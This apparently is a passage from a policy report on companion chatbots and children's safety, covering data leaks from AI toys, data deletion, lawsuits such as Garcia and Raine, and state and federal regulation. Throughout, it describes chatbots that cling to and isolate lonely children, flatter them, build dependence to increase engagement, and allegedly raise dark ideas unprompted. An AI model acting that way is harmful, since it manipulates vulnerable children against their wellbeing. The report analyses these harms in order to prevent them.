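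European data protection law covers people of every age, so a regulator does not have to show that a user was a child to act. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had not explained that use clearly. Luka also had no way of checking users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

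The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. European law can regulate training more directly than the two American memory clauses can, because it requires a company to have a lawful basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. But enforcement was slow, with more than two years between the order and the fine.

### Talking toys that leaked

Strangers can get a child's conversations even if the company that holds them never sells them. In 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the maker of CloudPets, soft toys that let children and their families exchange voice messages, had left a database open on the internet without a password. It held details of more than 800,000 accounts and gave access to about two million recordings. Other people had already found it, and some had demanded a ransom.

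Those toys only passed on messages. Newer ones hold conversations, so a leak can reveal what a child is like. In January 2026 Wired reported that two researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had opened the web console of Bondu, an AI soft toy, just by logging in with a Google account. They could read more than 50,000 chat transcripts, along with children's names, birth dates and family details. The exposed chats included the history the toy used to make later conversations more personal, which made it seem like a friend.

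Bondu fixed the flaw quickly and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it. Neither case shows that somebody used a recording to approach a child. But a person who knew a six-year-old's favourite game, her brother's name and what frightened her could easily win her trust. Most adults could not guess these details, and the child cannot change them after a leak as she could a password.

A toy company can reduce this danger most reliably by keeping less. If Bondu had deleted every transcript after a day and stored only a few harmless preferences, the researchers would have found very little. A time limit on storage would protect children from both data thieves and anyone who buys the records in a bankruptcy, unlike New York's twelve-hour limit on use. California, however, requires an operator to keep conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years once it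 has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself in connection with her conversations with the chatbot. The operator may not delete the child's account during that time. This helps a family or a court find out what happened, but it also leaves the most sensitive chats on the company's servers the longest, so the operator should store them separately and let very few people open them.

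### What deletion can and cannot undo

Deleting a stored note takes effect at once. If the girl's mother has the operator remove the note about lunch, Rowan can't use it in the next session. But the original chat may still be stored elsewhere, and the chatbot could write the same note again from it. Deleting the chat as well removes that source, but not backups the operator hasn't yet overwritten or copies it has given to others.

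Training is much harder to reverse, because no particular group of the model's weights holds the girl's messages. The model may have memorised a few passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in the data, and people can sometimes extract these. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that even if the company deletes every minor's chats, the buyer still gets models that may have learned from them. The company says it trains its models on users' interactions.

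| What the operator does | What this removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the note | The chatbot's ready access to the detail | The original chat |
| Deletes the chats | The source of new notes | Backups, other people's copies, trained models |
| Adjusts the model to "forget" | Some memorised passages | Traces that further training may bring back |
| Retrains without her chats | Anything the model learned from her alone | Habits it learned from other users |
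| Destroys the model | Everything in that copy | Other copies, and models built from it |

Developers can try to remove particular material from a model without retraining it from scratch. These methods take little computing, but researchers have repeatedly recovered material that seemed to be gone. The only sure way to remove the influence of the girl's chats is to retrain the model without them, and a company is unlikely to do that each time one child asks.

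A regulator can demand more when the data came from many children. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy data they had collected from under-13s through a weight-loss app, along with any models built from it. It had earlier imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum. The attorneys general cited such cases in their objection and asked the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data from the sale. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied. The ombudsman could use these records to identify models trained on minors' data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that her review covers the company's AI assets as well as its chats.

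Removing children's data would not make the chatbot safe for children, because it could still have habits, such as clinging to users, that it also learned from adults. To remove those habits, the developer would have to stop rewarding long conversations and retrain the model.

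## Who can be made to answer for the harm?

A court can order a company to retrain a clingy model only if somebody can bring the company to court and prove that it did wrong. Bans, lists of forbidden replies and duties of care all depend on this too, so they achieve little against an operator that has run out of money or can't be found. Parents have brought the best-known cases so far. Some have ended in settlements, but no jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot harmed a child.

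### What a family has to prove

Suppose the girl who practises French lost her friends over a year with Rowan and became seriously depressed. Her parents could sue the operator under two main theories. Under strict product liability, a company pays for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines, for example, argue ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Courts in California also let plaintiffs argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, and pointing to a safer design improves their chances. The Raines say OpenAI already had one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company used software to block requests for copyrighted material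 but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

The other theory is negligence. The parents would have to show that the operator owed their daughter a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure injured her. Neither theory requires intent, so the operator could lose even if it never planned for Rowan to exploit anyone. It also could not escape liability just by showing that a tougher child would have been fine, because American courts generally make a liable defendant pay for the whole injury, even when the victim was unusually fragile.

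Causation is harder to prove. When a car's brakes fail, the cause of the crash is clear, but Rowan influenced the girl through thousands of messages, none of them decisive. Her lawyers would therefore blame the design features behind the messages, such as the memory, the evening notifications and the training that rewarded long conversations. They would still have to show that she would probably have stayed well with a safer design.

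Statistics may not be enough to prove that a chatbot harmed a particular child. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 lonely children use a chatbot that doesn't cling, and 100 of them become depressed within a year. Another 10,000 similar children use one that does, and 130 become depressed. The clinging has caused about 30 extra cases, but nobody can tell which ones, so each of the 130 depressed children has only a 23% chance (30 in 130) of being one of them. No family could win on these figures alone, because a plaintiff has to show that the company more likely than not caused the injury. The probability for any one child would exceed 50% only if the clinging more than doubled the number of cases.

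A family could strengthen its case with evidence about its own child, such as chat logs in which Rowan talks the girl out of seeing friends and she then stays at home. A regulator that only wants to stop the clinging has an easier task, because it can rely on the 30 extra cases without identifying the children.

Juries can accept that a design did harm gradually. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. In social media cases, lawyers can point to features that work the same way whatever the posts contain, but much of what Rowan does to the girl consists of words.

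### The ruling in the Garcia case

The most important American ruling on companion chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's claims over the death of her son. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they would then make a valid case.

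Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining what made them alike. Conway also cited a remark by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that people may not be making an expressive choice when they leave the decision to a language model.

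Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this part of the ruling plainly wrong, because speech means stringing words together, and says the court could instead have asked who the speaker was. He is probably right that a higher court would treat the question differently than Conway did, but no higher court reviewed the ruling. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out.

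For product liability, Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained of defects, such as the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the human mannerisms built into the characters, but not where she complained of ideas or expressions. Goldman considers this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is stronger for flattery, which consists of words, than for notifications. Clinging falls in between, because it also consists of words, but the chatbot may have learned it from a reward that the operator chose.

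The negligence ruling bears on Fraser and colleagues' argument that a company owes care because of its power over the user. A hospital must try to prevent a patient's suicide because it has custody of the patient. Garcia's lawyers argued that a company's control over its chatbot creates a similar duty, but Conway found that they had cited no legal authority for this. She found a duty on more ordinary grounds, because the company had allegedly released a product it knew to be risky and could control the risk.

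Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had developed an earlier model. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and specialised computing that the app needed to run, and that Google's own staff had warned of the dangers. If so, Google might be liable for making a defective component, or for knowingly helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product.

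### What the settlements left open

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. The settlement ended the Garcia case before any court had considered its merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

| Question | Ruling of May 2025 | After the settlement |
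|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot's output protected speech? | The judge was not ready to say so | Open |
| Is a companion app a product? | Yes, for defects in the app, but not for ideas expressed in it | One trial judge's view, which other courts may ignore |
| Did the company owe its user a duty of care? | Yes, if the allegations were true | The same |
| Can a company that supplied the technology be liable? | Possibly | Open |
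| Did the chatbot cause the death? | Not considered | Open |

By settling, the families avoided years of litigation that they might have lost, and the companies avoided a trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that even a defendant with a good legal argument may first have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. Other families and regulators would have learned from such records, which could have shown whether Character.AI knew that its characters acted clingy toward lonely teenagers. A judge or legislature could limit this loss of information by requiring companies to disclose their safety tests even when they settle.

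### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

The Raines' lawsuit is still pending. In early 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate it with 11 other cases against OpenAI, so that one court in San Francisco could handle them all. In July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December there were 33. Many of the plaintiffs are adults or their families. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists only two minors in the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' original request: Adam Raine and a 17-year-old.

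Judge Ethan Schulman must now address whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a question that Conway answered only in part. OpenAI calls it a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That classification would spare the company strict product liability. Conway noted in her ruling that courts had split on whether virtual platforms such as social media sites are products. If OpenAI wins the point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove both that the chatbot was dangerous and that the company was careless. Chambers sees courts moving towards a middle course of asking whether a particular feature works like a product's warning, default setting or safety mechanism. That approach would suit cases about memory and notifications.

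OpenAI's main defence on the facts is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. A jury could believe the company's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts and still find that the chatbot made things worse. Under California law, a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only one.

In one of the newest lawsuits, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to the boy and raised dark ideas unprompted to keep him engaged. If courts let such cases proceed, a ruling in San Francisco could protect children in countries that have no chatbot laws.

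### Regulators and state attorneys general

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency can study an industry this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it can demand internal records that families would otherwise have to sue for. It does not seem to have published its findings or brought a case based on them.

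States have been more active. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, a day after news of the settlements with the families. Its attorney general accused the company of preying on children and breaking state consumer protection law. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine brought a narrower case on 1 May, over characters that posed as medical professionals. Because practising medicine without a licence is illegal, the board doesn't have to prove that anyone became dependent or fell ill. The board can't do much, however, about a chatbot like Rowan, which claims only to be a friend.

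Both cases were still open when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October. The coalition of 40 attorneys general attached both complaints to its first court filing to warn buyers of what a sale would have to resolve. It listed nine conditions, Rijo reports, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to. Bankruptcy law halts most private lawsuits against the company, but states may continue cases that protect the public. They can obtain an order against harmful conduct, but must wait with other creditors to collect any money.

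Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company built dependence to increase engagement, and they also object to how it collected children's data. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but nine state courts will hear these cases and Florida's, and they may well disagree.

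An attorney general who sues over false safety claims does not have to show that ChatGPT injured a particular child. But a company can fix a false claim by dropping it. If Rowan's operator stopped advertising the app as safe for children and changed nothing else, it would resolve part of the complaint, but the girl would still receive the same messages. States can challenge the design itself under laws against unfair practices, but then they need much the same evidence of harm as the families do.

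Meta's settlement of August 2026 shows how much such cases can achieve once states have strong evidence. After years of litigation over social media, Meta reached one agreement with a large group of states and another with Texas. Together they require many changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost the company about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The agreements may not cover Meta's AI characters. The states' lawsuits concerned features such as endless feeds and notifications. A general limit on teenagers' time or notifications in Instagram might restrict a character inside the app, but a rule about feeds would not stop the character from telling a child that it had missed her.

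### Congress

A federal law could give all American children the same protection and end some of the court disputes, but the House and Senate differ on what it should require. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the act would make chatbots disclose that they are AI but leaves out the duty of care that many senators want.

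On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals of its own, covering addictive design and AI chatbots, among other issues. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless". The committee unanimously passed the best known of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The act contains a duty of care, but earlier versions applied mainly to services where users share content or messages with each other. Unless the final text is broader, a private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside the duty, as it probably does under Europe's Digital Services Act.

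Two other Senate bills would do more about companion chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would forbid chatbots from imitating human emotions in order to isolate children or make them dependent. It would also require risk assessments before children could use a system and annual independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill's wording may leave a loophole, because an operator could say that its chatbot picked up its affectionate manner in training and that nobody meant it to isolate anyone. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products, so judges would no longer have to decide case by case whether they are.

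None of these bills has become law, and all of them lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

Congress could also weaken children's protection by overriding state laws. Supporters of a federal override say companies cannot comply with dozens of different rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them, but he exempted child-safety laws from that request. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so New York's and California's laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

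The House package contains no clause overriding state AI laws and lets states adopt stronger protections for children. A coalition of 44 attorneys general still warned that the package could limit their power to enforce such protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a separate bill that would address catastrophic AI risks, such as biological and nuclear threats, and override state AI laws. They had not published a text.

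| What Congress might override | New York's and California's chatbot laws | Ordinary lawsuits and consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on catastrophic risk | Survive | Survive |
| All state AI laws, except those on child safety | Probably survive, at least as far as they protect minors | Probably survive |
| All state AI laws, without exception | Probably fall | Probably survive, but companies would dispute it |

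The last case would be the worst for children, because the federal duty would cover disasters but not harm to a lonely twelve-year-old. Families could probably still sue under general laws that apply to every business, but a company would argue that a jury verdict on its chatbot's design is another form of state AI regulation.

### Bankrupt companies and apps abroad

A family that wins against a bankrupt company may collect very little. If creditors are owed $100 million and only $10 million remains, a family awarded $1 million receives about $100,000. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of most old claims, so the family usually cannot pursue the new owner. Legislators could require operators that serve children to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to examine a chatbot before it harmed anyone.

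Families can also sue someone with more money. Garcia sued the founders personally, and Conway gave her time to gather evidence on whether they had controlled the company so closely that a court could treat it as their own. She also sued Google, which supplied services to the company. Goldman worries that holding suppliers liable could make any developer who lets others build on its model liable for whatever they build, and that developers would respond by offering only their own products. Conway's ruling was narrower, because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to one company and knew of the danger.

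An operator abroad can ignore an American judgment if it has no property in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an American representative whom plaintiffs could sue, though the least scrupulous companies are the least likely to comply. Regulators have more influence over the app stores and payment companies that a foreign app needs to find users easily and charge them, because these businesses usually have offices and assets within a regulator's reach. A child can still open a free website, but an operator that cannot sell subscriptions has less reason to keep her talking.

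### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. A teenager with a good computer can then set up a companion with a lasting memory and any personality he likes. No company runs it, so nobody checks his age, limits his time or notices if he writes about suicide. But nobody profits from keeping him online either, and nobody else receives his chats. Probably few children do this now, but it becomes easier as small models improve.

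It is unclear whether the developer of such a model would have to answer for harm. Conway held that Google would not be liable as a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. A developer who publishes a model and has no further part in its use could rely on this ruling. A family could reply that the model itself was defective, for example because its developer had trained it to cling to users. Developers can make a model safer before release, but other people can retrain it and remove the protections. Australia's rules for sites that distribute models may be more effective, because a site can refuse to host a model that someone has plainly adapted for sexual conversations with child characters.

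### Offenders who use AI against children

Grooming or blackmailing a child is already a serious crime, with or without AI. Rules for chatbot operators add little protection against offenders, who can run a downloaded model privately and will ignore any duty to protect the child.

From October 2021 to March 2023, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of offenders extorting money from minors online over sexual images. They counted at least 12,600 victims, most of them boys, and at least 20 suicides. These crimes mostly predate capable AI agents, so they show how much harm people can do without them. In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were also using AI to turn ordinary photos into sexual images for blackmail, and that children were among the victims. In September 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds and removes images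 of child abuse, reported a website whose chatbots offered sexual scenarios with child characters, along with illegal AI-generated images.

The evidence on AI that builds a relationship to exploit someone comes mainly from fraud against adults. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that romance scammers were using its model to write warm messages to their targets. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues had adults chat for a week with a human and an AI agent, without telling them which was which. At the end, 46% did what the agent asked, while 18% did what the human asked. The experiment was small and the request harmless, but it suggests an agent can win trust at least as well as a person.

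No police force seems to have published a confirmed case in which an AI agent groomed or extorted a child by itself over weeks or months. Europol, the EU's police agency, has warned that language models help criminals tailor messages to their victims and automate parts of their work, and the British children's charity NSPCC counts grooming among the risks of generative AI. A case involving an agent acting alone is plausible because winning a child's trust takes an offender a lot of time, which limits how many children he can approach, and an agent could remove that limit. Investigators might also miss such cases, since a child would rarely know whether a person had written the messages.

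An offender's agent still has to contact the child, usually through a game, a social network or a messaging app. The law can be enforced against the operators of these services. They can stop strangers from messaging children by default, look for accounts that contact many children at once, and give children a quick way to report blackmail. These measures work whether a person or a program writes the messages.
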